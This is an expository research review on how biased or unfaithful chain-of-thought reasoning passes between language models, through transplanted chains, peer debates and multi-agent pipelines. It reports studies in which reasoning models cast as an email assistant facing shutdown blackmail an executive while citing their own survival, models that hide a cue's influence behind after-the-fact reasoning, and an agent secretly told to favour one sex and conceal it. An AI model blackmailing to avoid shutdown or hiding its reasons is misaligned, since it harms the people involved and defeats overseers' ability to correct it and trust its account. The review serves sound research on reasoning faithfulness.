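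The cues also differed in whether they affected the answer directly or through the chain of thought. The metadata tag mostly acted directly, and the black squares mostly acted through the chain. The professor's hint fell in between, with a larger direct effect for gemma-3-4b-it on two question sets and a larger effect through the chain for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that when a tag gives the answer away, the model tends to justify it afterwards, whereas a subtle pattern has to affect the answer through the reasoning. That seems right, and it means that neither account holds for every cue.

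A single chain can also contain both kinds of text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models the role of a company's email assistant that is about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. Some chains that led to blackmail included statements about the model's own survival. When these statements were resampled, they disappeared after one to four attempts, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. The most striking reason in a chain may therefore have little effect on the model's decision, and a reader who deletes it may leave the more influential sentences in place.

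Suppose a hidden cue leads the source model to answer B. The reader model then receives a slanted selection of facts. Half the chain should carry part of the slant, and deleting the final letter should leave much of it. Even if the source resists the cue and answers C, its chain may contain a weaker case for C than usual, which is how the reader in the earlier invented example could shift further than the source.

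Suppose instead that the source chose B before writing its reasoning. The source didn't need the text to reach its answer, but the reader hasn't seen the professor's remark and has only the text to rely on. A model that has already chosen B may still write a very good case for it. The three-dots test can't detect this danger, because it leaves the hint in the prompt and checks only whether the source needed its own argument. If the case for B is poor, the reader learns little from the source except that it chose B.

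### Chains that argue for one answer and give another

At the extreme, the reasoning supports the correct answer and the model gives the cued one anyway. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call such chains *inconsistent* and found them in models that take images as well as text. In one example, a model is asked whether a refrigerator or a door is closer to the camera. It writes that the refrigerator looks smaller and more distant and that the door is nearer the foreground. In the next sentence it concludes from these observations that the refrigerator is closer, without mentioning the cue that favoured that answer.

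Most of the evidence comes from 100 questions of this type. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right object and one with a cue pointing to the wrong object. The cue could be a hint in the text, asterisks around an option, the order of the options, or something visual, such as a thicker box around one object. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each chain of reasoning contradicted its own answer or suddenly reversed direction.

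Inconsistent chains were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong object, as one would expect if the model had worked out the right answer and then abandoned it. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning often said they were following the cue when they changed their answer, while other models usually gave no explanation. Inconsistent chains were less common with visual cues, so readers can't rely on contradictions to detect the bias.

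In the refrigerator example, only the stated answer can pass the bias on. If someone deleted it, the remaining sentences would lead a reader to the correct answer, the door. When this chain is transplanted, the rate should stay low until the last sentence and then jump. If a cue produced many such chains, an experimenter could find a clear transmission effect with the full text and the opposite effect with the answers removed.

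Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, asked more generally whether biased answers come with biased reasoning. They gave five small models questions from BBQ, a benchmark in which a stereotype suggests an answer that the facts don't support. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which one committed a crime, when the text doesn't say. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, labelled each chain of thought as biased or unbiased. These labels correlated with bias in the answers, but all the correlations were below 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, they ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that a model can give a biased answer without biased thoughts.

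That is surely true of some answers, but we can't tell from the correlations how many. The study counted an answer as biased whenever it differed from the benchmark's correct one, so a cautious reply of "not enough information" would count as biased when the text did identify the culprit. The correlation between two yes-or-no labels also cannot reach 1 when one label is more common than the other. If 20% of the chains were biased and 40% of the answers were wrong, the correlation could not exceed about 0.61, even if every biased chain led to a wrong answer. Mistakes by the labelling model would usually lower the correlation further.

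Rajwal and colleagues also put each model's own thoughts back into its prompt. Biased thoughts made the answers worse, and unbiased thoughts generally made them better, so the text influenced the answers despite the moderate correlations. But this isn't a transplant in the earlier sense, because the question still named the groups and the model could reapply the stereotype without relying on those thoughts.

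## Whether biased reasoning carries over to a different model

The transplants described so far put reasoning back into the model that wrote it. A different model has different knowledge and makes different mistakes, so it might catch the false claim about the specific heat of metal that the first model missed. A 2026 write-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), tested this by moving Macar and colleagues' chains into two smaller models. It has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, so its results call for some caution.

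### The same chains in two smaller models

The chains came from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and again followed the professor's hint without mentioning it. One of the new readers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a smaller model from the same family as the source. DeepSeek made both by training existing Qwen models on the output of its much larger R1 model. Alibaba trained the other reader, Qwen3-1.7B, separately. The researcher followed the original transplant procedure, again with 100 continuations at each cut in the chain.

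The 14B model's chains influenced its 1.5B sibling nearly as much as they influenced the 14B model itself, and influenced Qwen3-1.7B about a third less. With no transplanted text, the 1.5B model chose the cued answer 28.7% of the time. With the full chain, it did so 92.5% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B went from 30.6% to 77.1%. On the 28 questions that the two experiments share, the 14B model went from 30.3% to 99.3% when it read its own chains.

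Qwen3's average combines two very different results. Given the full chain, it chose the cued answer almost every time on most questions, but less than about 30% of the time on a smaller group. The full chain also includes the closing sentences, where a model usually states its conclusion, so some of the increase in how often both readers chose the cued answer may come from copying it.

### Correct chains move the readers too

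The researcher then repeated the experiment with chains that the 14B model had written without the hint and that reached the correct answer. Correct answers rose by 57.3 percentage points in the 1.5B model, from 33.4% to 90.7%, and by 47.6 points in Qwen3, from 36.4% to 84.1%. The cued chains had raised the rate of cued answers by 63.8 and 46.5 points, respectively. Both models seem to follow the 14B model's reasoning in general, with no sign that biased reasoning influences them more. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a model that ignored these chains would avoid the bias but lose the benefit of correct reasoning.

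The control also allows a rough estimate of the transmission effect, which the researcher did not calculate. After a correct chain, the 1.5B model gives the correct answer 90.7% of the time, so it can give the cued answer at most 9.3% of the time. After a cued chain, it gives the cued answer 92.5% of the time. Replacing a correct chain with a cued one therefore makes the cued answer at least 83 percentage points more common. The same subtraction for Qwen3 gives at least 61 points. If a hint made the source write a cued chain instead of a correct one in an extra 10% of its runs, the cued answer would become at least 8 points more common in the 1.5B model and 6 points more common in Qwen3. This assumes that the hand-picked chains are typical of what the source writes, and they may not be.

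Like the original transplants, the experiment didn't include wrong reasoning chains written without a hint, so it can't show whether the professor's remark makes wrong arguments more convincing or only more common.

### Resistance depends on the reader's prior

To test whether Qwen3 resisted some of the cued chains because it detected something wrong with them, the researcher compared its responses to both kinds of chain on the 35 questions that had both. Four of the questions fitted no clear pattern, and the table shows the averages for the other 31.

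| Response of Qwen3-1.7B | Questions | Cued answer, no chain | Correct answer, no chain | Cued answer after cued chain | Correct answer after correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both chains | 18 | 41% | 33% | 96% | 97% |
| Resisted the cued chain | 7 | 1% | 49% | 15% | 98% |
| Resisted the correct chain | 6 | 34% | 5% | 97% | 23% |

The researcher concludes that resistance comes from the model's prior. Qwen3 resisted cued chains where it already favoured the right answer, and correct chains where it already favoured the wrong one. If its resistance had depended on the quality of the arguments, it should have accepted the correct chains.

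That conclusion seems broadly right, but "favoured the wrong one" is a little strong. On the six questions where Qwen3 did not follow the correct chain, it had given the cued answer only 34% of the time by itself, less often than on the questions where it followed both chains. But it had almost never given the correct answer on those six questions, or the cued answer on the seven where it did not follow the cued chain. A better summary is that Qwen3 did not follow arguments for answers it would hardly ever give by itself.

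The difference matters if we hope a capable reader will filter out the bias. On the 18 questions in the first row, Qwen3 answered correctly a third of the time without the cued chain, but with it Qwen3 gave the wrong answer 96% of the time. A reader that sometimes answers heat conduction and sometimes specific heat would probably go along with the paragraph about the spoon.

The researcher sorted the questions after seeing the responses, and two of the groups are tiny. A proper test would measure the prior before predicting which chains won't change the reader's answer on new questions. But *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that priors matter on this kind of question. Four small models, including Qwen3-1.7B, were given growing portions of a stronger model's chain and made to answer immediately. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the readers' scores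 already differed before they saw any reasoning. Their ranking stayed roughly the same through much of the chain, and their scores converged only near its end. On competition mathematics, where the models could rarely produce an answer without working it out, their scores were almost identical throughout.

### Why the sibling followed more readily

The 1.5B model followed both the cued and the correct chain on 29 of the 35 questions, compared with 18 for Qwen3. The researcher suggests two reasons. Macar and colleagues had selected questions on which the hint could sway the 14B model, and the 1.5B model, which was trained on the same R1 output, probably has many of the same weak spots. Distillation may also leave a model with weaker priors, because it learns to imitate another model's answers. Testing the 1.5B model on a random sample of MMLU would help distinguish between these explanations.

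Related models may also write and read reasoning in more compatible formats. *CoT-X* (2025) interprets its results this way. It compared eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models and found that reasoning chains consistently helped models from the same family more than models from the other. DeepSeek chains also worked better for Qwen3 models than Qwen3 chains did for DeepSeek models. The replication moved chains from DeepSeek to Qwen3, so it may have tested the easier direction.

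The phrase "across model families" in the replication's title also somewhat overstates how different the models are. The 14B model was a Qwen model before DeepSeek retrained it, and Qwen3 uses the same family of tokenizers, the software that splits text into units. A model from an unrelated developer might be less affected by the biased reasoning.

### Problems with the data

The main results rest on only 36 questions, which are a poor guide to questions in general because of how Macar and colleagues selected them. The researcher also found that the 47 entries in the original data covered only 38 different MMLU questions, so some of Macar and colleagues' chains counted more than once. The 14B model still reached 99.3% after the replication removed the duplicates, so the duplicates don't explain the original result.

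A smaller problem is that the script only recognized answers given as a letter in parentheses, but Qwen3 often put its answer in a mathematical box. The script therefore discarded about 6% of Qwen3's responses overall and more than half on three questions. When the researcher reran those three questions, the boxed answers matched the cue about as often as those in parentheses but were correct 14 percentage points less often. Qwen3's score after correct chains may therefore be slightly too high, while its score after cued chains should be about right.

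Both readers are also roughly a tenth the size of the source. This leaves open whether a weaker model's biased reasoning can mislead a stronger one.

### Ordinary mistakes in a stronger reader

Pal and colleagues tested some pairs of that kind, though without hidden cues. In their experiment, described earlier, five reasoning models read one another's chains with the stated answers deleted. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on 100 medical calculation questions from the MedCalc-Bench benchmark fell by nearly half when it read chains from a far smaller model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B.

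GPT-OSS-20B was unusually easy to mislead. With the same chains, the accuracy of two larger readers, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, fell by only 6 and 4 points, which could be chance on 100 questions. Pal and colleagues also ran a version that left the stated answers in, and here the larger readers lost more:

| Reader | Accuracy with no reasoning | With the 1.5B model's chains, answers deleted | With the 1.5B model's chains, answers left in |
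|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 24% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 30% | 22% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 34% | 29% |

Deleting the answers removed more than half of the damage to the two larger readers, but hardly any of the damage to GPT-OSS-20B. So the protection from deletion depends on the reader, and it may also depend on how much was deleted. In a medical calculation, the reader has little left to work out if the chain still contains the formula and the patient's values, even without the final number.

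Good chains helped weak readers in the same way. The 1.5B model got 10% of the calculations right with no reasoning and 34% when given chains from QwQ-32B. As in the replication, the readers followed both good and bad reasoning.

Pal and colleagues also found that training can make a model's chains more persuasive without making them more accurate. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5B DeepSeek model on medical calculations, then gave its chains to the same five readers. Agreement among the readers rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a small Llama model, the same training raised both agreement and accuracy. Because a persuasive chain can spread a wrong answer, developers who train for better reasoning would need to check persuasiveness and accuracy separately.

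These were ordinary mistakes, but they show that a weaker model's faulty reasoning can pull a stronger model away from the right answer. A hidden cue's influence would have to work this way to spread from a weaker model to a stronger one. The mistakes don't show how often a cue would produce such reasoning.

### Answering at once and continuing to reason

Pal and colleagues' readers had to answer as soon as the borrowed chain of reasoning ended, while the readers in the transplants could continue reasoning first. Continuing might protect a reader by letting it check the chain. Cheng and colleagues compared the two conditions, using three stronger models as sources and splitting each chain into ten parts.

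When readers had to answer at once on competition mathematics problems that the source got right, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the chain had stated the result. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point, so they were building on the partial argument. On MMLU-Pro, 64% came before that point even when readers had to answer at once, probably because they could often answer the question without the chain.

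If biased chains work the same way, deleting the conclusion would protect a model that reads the chain and answers a mathematics problem immediately, but it would do much less for a model that can continue the biased argument and reach the conclusion itself. This is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues counted only correct answers and always passed chains from stronger models to weaker ones.

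When given complete chains of reasoning, the readers came within half a percentage point of the source's accuracy on both mathematics and MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-1.7B scores 63% on the MMLU-Pro questions with its own reasoning, while the sources score between 76% and 83%. The readers probably adopted many of the source's mistakes along with its correct answers, although similar accuracy alone doesn't prove this.

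### A single borrowed sentence and a whole chain

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues seems to conflict with these results. They reused the scenario in which an email assistant faces shutdown and could resort to blackmail, and added one about whistleblowing. At five influential places in each chain, they inserted a sentence that might discourage the model, for example by raising a doubt or suggesting an alternative. The sentences came from other models' chains, from the same model in a different context, or from the researchers. All three kinds had almost no effect on the final decision.

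Macar and colleagues also resampled the model at the same places until it wrote a suitable sentence itself. These sentences changed the decision much more, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

The inserted sentences probably had little effect because they didn't fit the reasoning around them. For example, when the model was discussing who had the passcode for the shutdown, inserting "But I'm not sure." had no effect, and the model went on to sort through the emails. The difference can't be mainly due to the sentences coming from another model, because sentences from the same model's other chains had just as little effect.

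Sentences borrowed from other models were often followed by an immediate change of plan. In the blackmail scenario, this happened after 64% of them. In one chain, "So maybe a different approach" was followed by the idea of asking the security team to block access. But reasoning often changes direction on its own, and these changes rarely lasted long enough to affect the decision. The model's own sentences preceded a change of plan only slightly more often, at 67%, so the immediate reaction doesn't explain why they had so much more effect on the decision.

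Whole chains have several advantages over a single inserted sentence. They support a particular answer, while most of the inserted sentences expressed a general doubt, and the sentences within a chain fit together. Unlike a model given one inserted sentence, a model given a whole chain also has no earlier reasoning of its own in the prompt to return to.

The invented example of the eleven reasoning steps shows how much the amount of text can matter. Without the professor's remark, the model answers B in about 25% of its runs. If someone writes one step for B into the chain and lets the model write the other ten, the answer is B about 37% of the time. With three such steps the figure is 68%, and with five it is 95%. A real chain is usually longer and the model can reconsider earlier steps, so one sentence should have less effect than it does here. This fits the gradual rise in the original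 transplants.

So the two results are compatible, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the amount of text and how much from its fit or its content. An experimenter could find out by interrupting a reader halfway through its own reasoning and inserting one, five or twenty consecutive sentences from a cued chain. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar test of whether 15 open-weight models could return to their own correct reasoning after misleading reasoning was inserted. Good benchmark scores did not account for this ability. It could also vary widely between checkpoints (saved versions of a model from one training run) when developers had filtered the training data aggressively. Results from one or two readers may therefore not hold for others that look similar.

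### Borrowed reasoning in the reader's own slot

The transplants are also limited evidence of how models respond to each other's explanations. A reasoning model writes its chain between special markers before it answers, and the replication, Pal and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all put the borrowed text there. Nothing indicates that another model wrote the text, so the model reading it continues it like its own unfinished reasoning. In ordinary use, a rationale usually arrives as a message from someone else, and the model can work through the question itself before accepting it.

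Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, came closer to ordinary use by putting the reasoning chain in the prompt as plain text. Four source models solved problems, then rewrote their solutions to include a fatal error and leave out the answer. Seven reader models, ranging from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, received these flawed chains for questions they had answered correctly alone. On average, they no longer answered correctly on 28% of the science questions, 30% of the commonsense questions, and 40% and 49% of the questions in two arithmetic sets.

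On the science questions, the largest reader model lost more of its correct answers than the smallest (36% for Llama3.1-70B and 26% for Gemma2-2B). The model that wrote the reasoning chains made a bigger difference. Chains from Phi4-Reasoning overturned 54% of the correct science answers, compared with 11% for chains from DeepSeek-R1-14B. Persuasion may not explain all of these losses, because the rates include answers that would have changed anyway. Annotators also judged about a quarter of the sampled chains incoherent, and that incoherence may have caused some of the changes.

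These sources were instructed to introduce errors. A source swayed by a hidden cue has no such instruction and may write a subtler argument. The prompt also presented the chain as "Logic" and asked the reader to answer "Using the logic provided", so a reader that followed a bad argument was following instructions. It might treat the same argument differently if it came from a peer whose answer it was free to reject.

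## What a reader takes from a peer's argument and from its bare answer

A model that reads another model's rationale gets both an answer and an argument for it, and either can change the reader's own answer. If the reader in the spoon example learns only that another model chose B, it has some evidence for B, since a competent model is usually right, but it learns nothing about spoons. The paragraph about specific heat gives the reader a reason for B, which it can repeat in its own explanation. Anyone who reads that explanation will see a claim about metal and no sign that it came from another model.

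Preventing models from seeing one another's answers should stop a bias that spreads through votes, but it would do much less against one that spreads through arguments.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between *normative* conformity, going along with a group to fit in, and *informational* conformity, treating other people's views as evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. It only partly matches the distinction between bare answers and arguments, because a bare answer is also evidence. A reader that adopts a peer's answer letter may be sensibly relying on the peer's competence.

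### Copies that resisted votes and followed arguments

Hao and colleagues designed their GPT-4o experiment to separate the effect of a peer's argument from that of its bare answer. In the two conditions described earlier, each copy reconsidered its first answer either alone or after seeing the other four copies' answers. In a third condition, it reconsidered the same first answer after seeing both the other answers and the reasoning behind them. The five copies disagreed on 1,040 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, which gave the 5,200 cases.

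In 3,277 cases the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these, it switched to a peer's answer once it saw the bare answers. In another 487 of the 3,277, it kept its answer after seeing the bare answers but switched to a peer's answer when it could read the reasoning.

| What the switch did | After bare answers (960) | Only after reasoning (487) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer | 349 | 146 |
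| Replaced a correct answer with a wrong one | 295 | 166 |
| Replaced one wrong answer with another | 316 | 175 |

Among the 487, new errors outnumbered corrections by 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either way, reading the reasoning did not let the copies accept good answers and reject bad ones. Part of the reason is that some copies had no good answer to adopt. Of the copies that began with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, about half had no peer with the correct one.

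The effect of the peers' reasoning depended on how many peers already agreed with the copy. The next table covers copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. Its last two columns include only the copies with at least one correct peer.

| Peers sharing the copy's answer | Correct copy adopts a wrong answer: bare answers | Same, with reasoning | Wrong copy adopts the correct answer: bare answers | Same, with reasoning |
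|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

A correct copy that no peer agreed with almost always changed its answer after reading the others' reasoning. When three peers agreed with it, it almost never did, and the lone dissenter's argument had no more effect than the dissenter's answer alone. So a single biased paragraph may have little effect on a reader whose other peers argue for the reader's answer. However, these cases also differ in difficulty, because a correct copy is more likely to be alone on a hard question.

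The figure of 487 probably overstates how many copies could resist votes but not arguments, because each copy was tested against the votes only once. In a follow-up, Hao and colleagues selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept a correct answer after seeing a bare wrong one. When they reran these cases with different prompts, GPT-4o adopted the bare wrong answer 45.5% of the time. A plausible argument for that answer still raised the rate to 72.4%.

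Across the 5,200 cases, the copies were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone, 44.5% after seeing bare answers, and 45.9% after seeing reasoning. The reasoning did not improve the majority vote over all 4,900 questions, which was right 77.35% of the time both with the reasoning and after the copies reconsidered alone.

### One wrong answer with four kinds of text

In a second experiment, Hao and colleagues held the wrong answer fixed and changed the text around it. The prompt gave the reader a question, a correct answer labelled as the reader's own earlier one, and a message from a single peer with a wrong answer. The message took one of four forms:

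- **Bare answer.** The peer only states its choice.
- **Assertion.** The peer adds that the choice is correct.
- **Generic text.** The peer adds remarks that would suit any question, for example that the option fits the overall context and nothing rules it out.
- **Question-specific argument.** The peer gives a plausible but wrong argument, written by GPT-5.4, about the question itself.

One of the specific arguments is that GARCH(1,1), a standard model of how the volatility of financial returns changes over time, captures the tendency of falling prices to raise volatility more than rising prices do. But according to the same argument, the model works with squared shocks. A fall and a rise of equal size have the same square, so an attentive reader could have refuted the argument from its own text.

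The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Question-specific argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The specific argument was the most effective message for every model. It beat the generic text by 9 points for GPT-4o, 25 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18 for Qwen3-Plus. It was also about 100 tokens longer, and Hao and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of the argument's quality. But length alone can't explain the pattern, because the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion and made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer. The generic text seemed to persuade GPT-4o more than the assertion did, but this advantage shrank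 to about 2 points in two other versions of the experiment, while the specific argument kept a clear lead in both.

The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues drew the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had appeared to abandon a correct answer after reading its peers' reasoning. The "earlier answer" in the prompt was also often not the one GPT-4o had given. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had originally chosen the answer that the peer now recommended. In a related run without a peer, it gave the wrong answer only 8.2% of the time, so it was not simply returning to its original choice unprompted. Still, a single letter from a peer may easily bring back an answer that the model was already inclined to give, which could partly explain why GPT-4o followed bare answers about three times as often as the other two models did.

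According to the earlier finding, models rarely follow arguments for answers they would hardly ever give themselves. Bare answers seem to have a similar limit. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models conformed readily to an answer close to their own output and hardly at all to a distant one.

An argument can also change how a reader judges a given answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and language models rated the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions, with and without rationales. Rationales for or against an answer shifted both groups' ratings.

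### Forcing an answer straight after reading

A reader that adopts a peer's answer usually writes some reasoning of its own first. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reader's answer has already changed by the time it writes that reasoning. They used three fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. The 2,400 questions were split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. Three copies of one model answered alone and then revised their answers over three rounds of debate. In a control condition called *reflection*, the copies revised their answers equally often without seeing one another's messages.

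The researchers then took responses in which a copy had changed its answer, removed all the reasoning the copy had written in that response, and forced it to answer immediately. They left out questions with numerical answers because the test needs a fixed set of options.

| Model | Forced answer matches the new answer, debate | Same, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
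| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the changes during debate, the model would have given the new answer before writing any reasoning. Some of these matches are due to chance, particularly on questions with only two options, but chance should also produce matches in reflection, where they were much rarer. Batra and colleagues conclude that in many debate turns the reader's reasoning elaborates on an answer the reader has already selected. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports that persuasive false text causes a similarly abrupt change inside models, with a sharp jump to the wrong answer rather than a gradual loss of confidence.

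One of the controls is hard to interpret. When Batra and colleagues inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer, the gap between debate and reflection fell from 43 points to 4.6. They conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect. But the gap shrank mostly because the reflection rate more than doubled, to 48.0%, while the debate rate fell only to 52.6%. The unrelated text may have made copies abandon their old answer, which on a two-option question always counts as matching the new one.

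If the reader does settle on an answer before writing its reasoning, a bare answer can lead it to write an argument for that answer. Suppose a reader sees only the answer B, adopts it, and then writes its own argument about specific heat. The next model receives a full argument for B, although the first message contained none. This is an inference from the timing, as Batra and colleagues did not follow such a chain.

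### Splitting the message in two

The forced answer can't show whether the reader copied a letter or absorbed an argument. To find out, Batra and colleagues used first-round messages from peers that disagreed with the reader. They showed the reader the full messages, only the final-answer lines, only the text before those lines, or no peer messages at all. Each time they measured the reader's preference for the peer's answer *Y* over its own earlier answer *X*:

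m = log P(*Y*) − log P(*X*)

Raising *m* by 1 multiplies the odds of *Y* against *X* by about 2.7. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer lines alone raised *m* by 0.59, the reasoning alone by 1.31, and the full messages by 1.95. If the reader initially gave *Y* a 20% chance against *X*, the answer lines would raise that to 31%, the reasoning to 48%, and the full messages to 64%.

The reasoning accounts for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects. This share was similar on knowledge (66%), values (70%) and safety questions (72%). Gemma's overall share was 60%, and on values questions all three models fell between 66% and 70%. The sum of the two effects almost exactly matched the effect of the full message for Qwen, but was smaller for Llama and larger for Gemma, so the percentages aren't exact shares of that effect.

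Batra and colleagues may also overstate what the argument contributes, because they deleted only the final-answer line and a model often states its conclusion earlier in the text. Some of the influence they attribute to reasoning could come from an answer that remained in it. Reasoning still has some influence after stricter deletion. Pal and colleagues used a separate model to remove the stated answers and still found more agreement among readers.

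### Who the message seems to come from

A message influences the reader more when it is presented as the reader's own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two messages, so that a peer's response appeared as the reader's previous opinion and the reader's real opinion appeared as the peer's. This shifted *m* towards the text now labelled as the reader's own by 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma, which multiplies the odds by between 2 and 4. Moving a message to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

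This strengthens the earlier doubt about the transplants, which put borrowed reasoning in the reader's own slot.

The peer's influence also depends on how it is described. The researchers introduced the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong raised *m* by 0.56, 0.88 and 1.91 in the three models. Calling the peer a professor added only 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

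Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied identity using only bare answers. They tested 12 open-weight models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that ranged from comparing line lengths to logical deduction. They kept only the questions a model got right on its own, then showed it each one afresh with answers from seven scripted peers, who all gave the same wrong letter without argument. In one version the model replied with only a letter, and in the other it explained its reasoning first.

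| Label on the seven peers | Wrong answer adopted, letter only | Wrong answer adopted, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same colour group as the reader | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Reader's own model family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% |

Assigning the reader to "Group Blue" and the peers to "Group Green", an arbitrary division, cut the rate at which the reader adopted wrong answer letters by two thirds. Labelling the peers as AI assistants raised the rate by about 4 points. Labelling them as humans or as members of the reader's own model family did not change it significantly compared with leaving them unlabelled.

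If one of the seven unlabelled peers gave the correct answer instead, the average hardly changed (14.1%). A lone correct peer from outside the reader's group even seemed to make the reader more likely to adopt the wrong answer. With six wrong peers from the group and one correct outsider, the reader adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% when all seven peers belonged to the group and were wrong.

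A hidden bias might therefore spread more easily among agents that a system describes as one team. But Soffer and colleagues measured only the influence of answer letters, so it is unclear whether a group label would change the influence of an argument by as much.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering halved the models' adoption of wrong letters from unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the differences between labels shrank too. The models had already seen the letters when they reasoned, so this does not test the effect of forming an independent view first.

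Reasoning before answering may protect a reader less when its peers give arguments. These readers had already solved every question once and saw only their peers' answers, so their own reasoning would mostly have led them back to the right answer. A peer's argument gives that reasoning something else to build on. In Hao and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o also wrote its reasoning before its answer, yet correct copies with no support from the others still abandoned their answers 95.9% of the time after reading the other copies' reasoning. The questions were harder and the model was different, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would give the same readers bare answer letters and full arguments on the same questions, with and without time to reason.

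Reasoning first can also make a reader reject good advice. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that when all the peers were correct, models that reasoned first were less likely to correct their mistakes, mainly because they kept their initial wrong answer. So the lower rate in Soffer and colleagues' experiment may partly reflect a general reluctance to change answers rather than a better ability to spot errors.

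### Wrong arguments without a hidden cue

None of these experiments gave the source a hidden cue. GPT-5.4 wrote its wrong arguments on request, the debating copies made ordinary mistakes, and Soffer and colleagues scripted the letters. The results show that readers are susceptible to plausible wrong arguments, but not that a cue such as the professor's remark would pass from one model to another in this way.

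If the remark only makes the source argue for B more often, the source's arguments should resemble ordinary mistaken ones, and the findings from the debates should roughly apply. The findings may not apply if the remark also changes how the source argues. For example, a source that writes "Wait" less often may show the reader fewer doubts. But a source nudged by a cue may argue less persuasively than GPT-5.4, whose task was to make a wrong answer look right.

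The debates also used copies of one model as both source and reader. A different reader might catch more of the mistakes, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus still adopted 37% and 54% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.4 argued for. Batra and colleagues' method of splitting messages could settle much of this uncertainty if someone applied it to rationales that one source wrote with and without the professor's remark.

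## Bias in pipelines and groups of models

Many systems pass text through several models in turn, with one summarizing the evidence, a second making the decision and perhaps a third reviewing it. If something biases the first model, the others may act on that bias without seeing its cause. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such a pipeline in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, using a cue that they could give to one model and withhold from the next.

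### An explainer with a secret preference

Wu and colleagues had a system of models predict which secondary school students would fail, using 395 student records from mathematics courses and 649 from Portuguese courses. An *explanation agent* (an agent is a model with a set role in a larger system) first read statistics about the dataset and described what tends to go with failure, such as absences and poor earlier grades. A *prediction agent* then read that description and estimated each student's chance of failing. In the most relevant runs, only the explanation agent received a secret instruction to favour one sex in borderline cases, stay accurate and not reveal the preference.

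The explanation agent's text works more like a set of guidelines for judging every student, whereas the paragraph about the spoon is an argument for a particular answer. The prediction agent's prompt included an instruction to rely strictly on those guidelines.

To measure the result, Wu and colleagues define *Favor Bias Strength* (FBS). Let *b* be the share of a group that the system predicts will fail when no agent has the secret instruction, and *r* the share when one does. Then:

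FBS = [*b*(favoured group) − *r*(favoured group)] + [*r*(other group) − *b*(other group)]

Suppose the system normally predicts that 30% of the women and 30% of the men will fail, but with the instruction it predicts 20% and 35%. FBS is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A negative value means the predictions moved against the favoured group.

When only the explanation agent has the instruction, each bracket is a transmission effect for one group. FBS adds the two, so a value of 0.20 may mean a shift of only 10 percentage points in each group.

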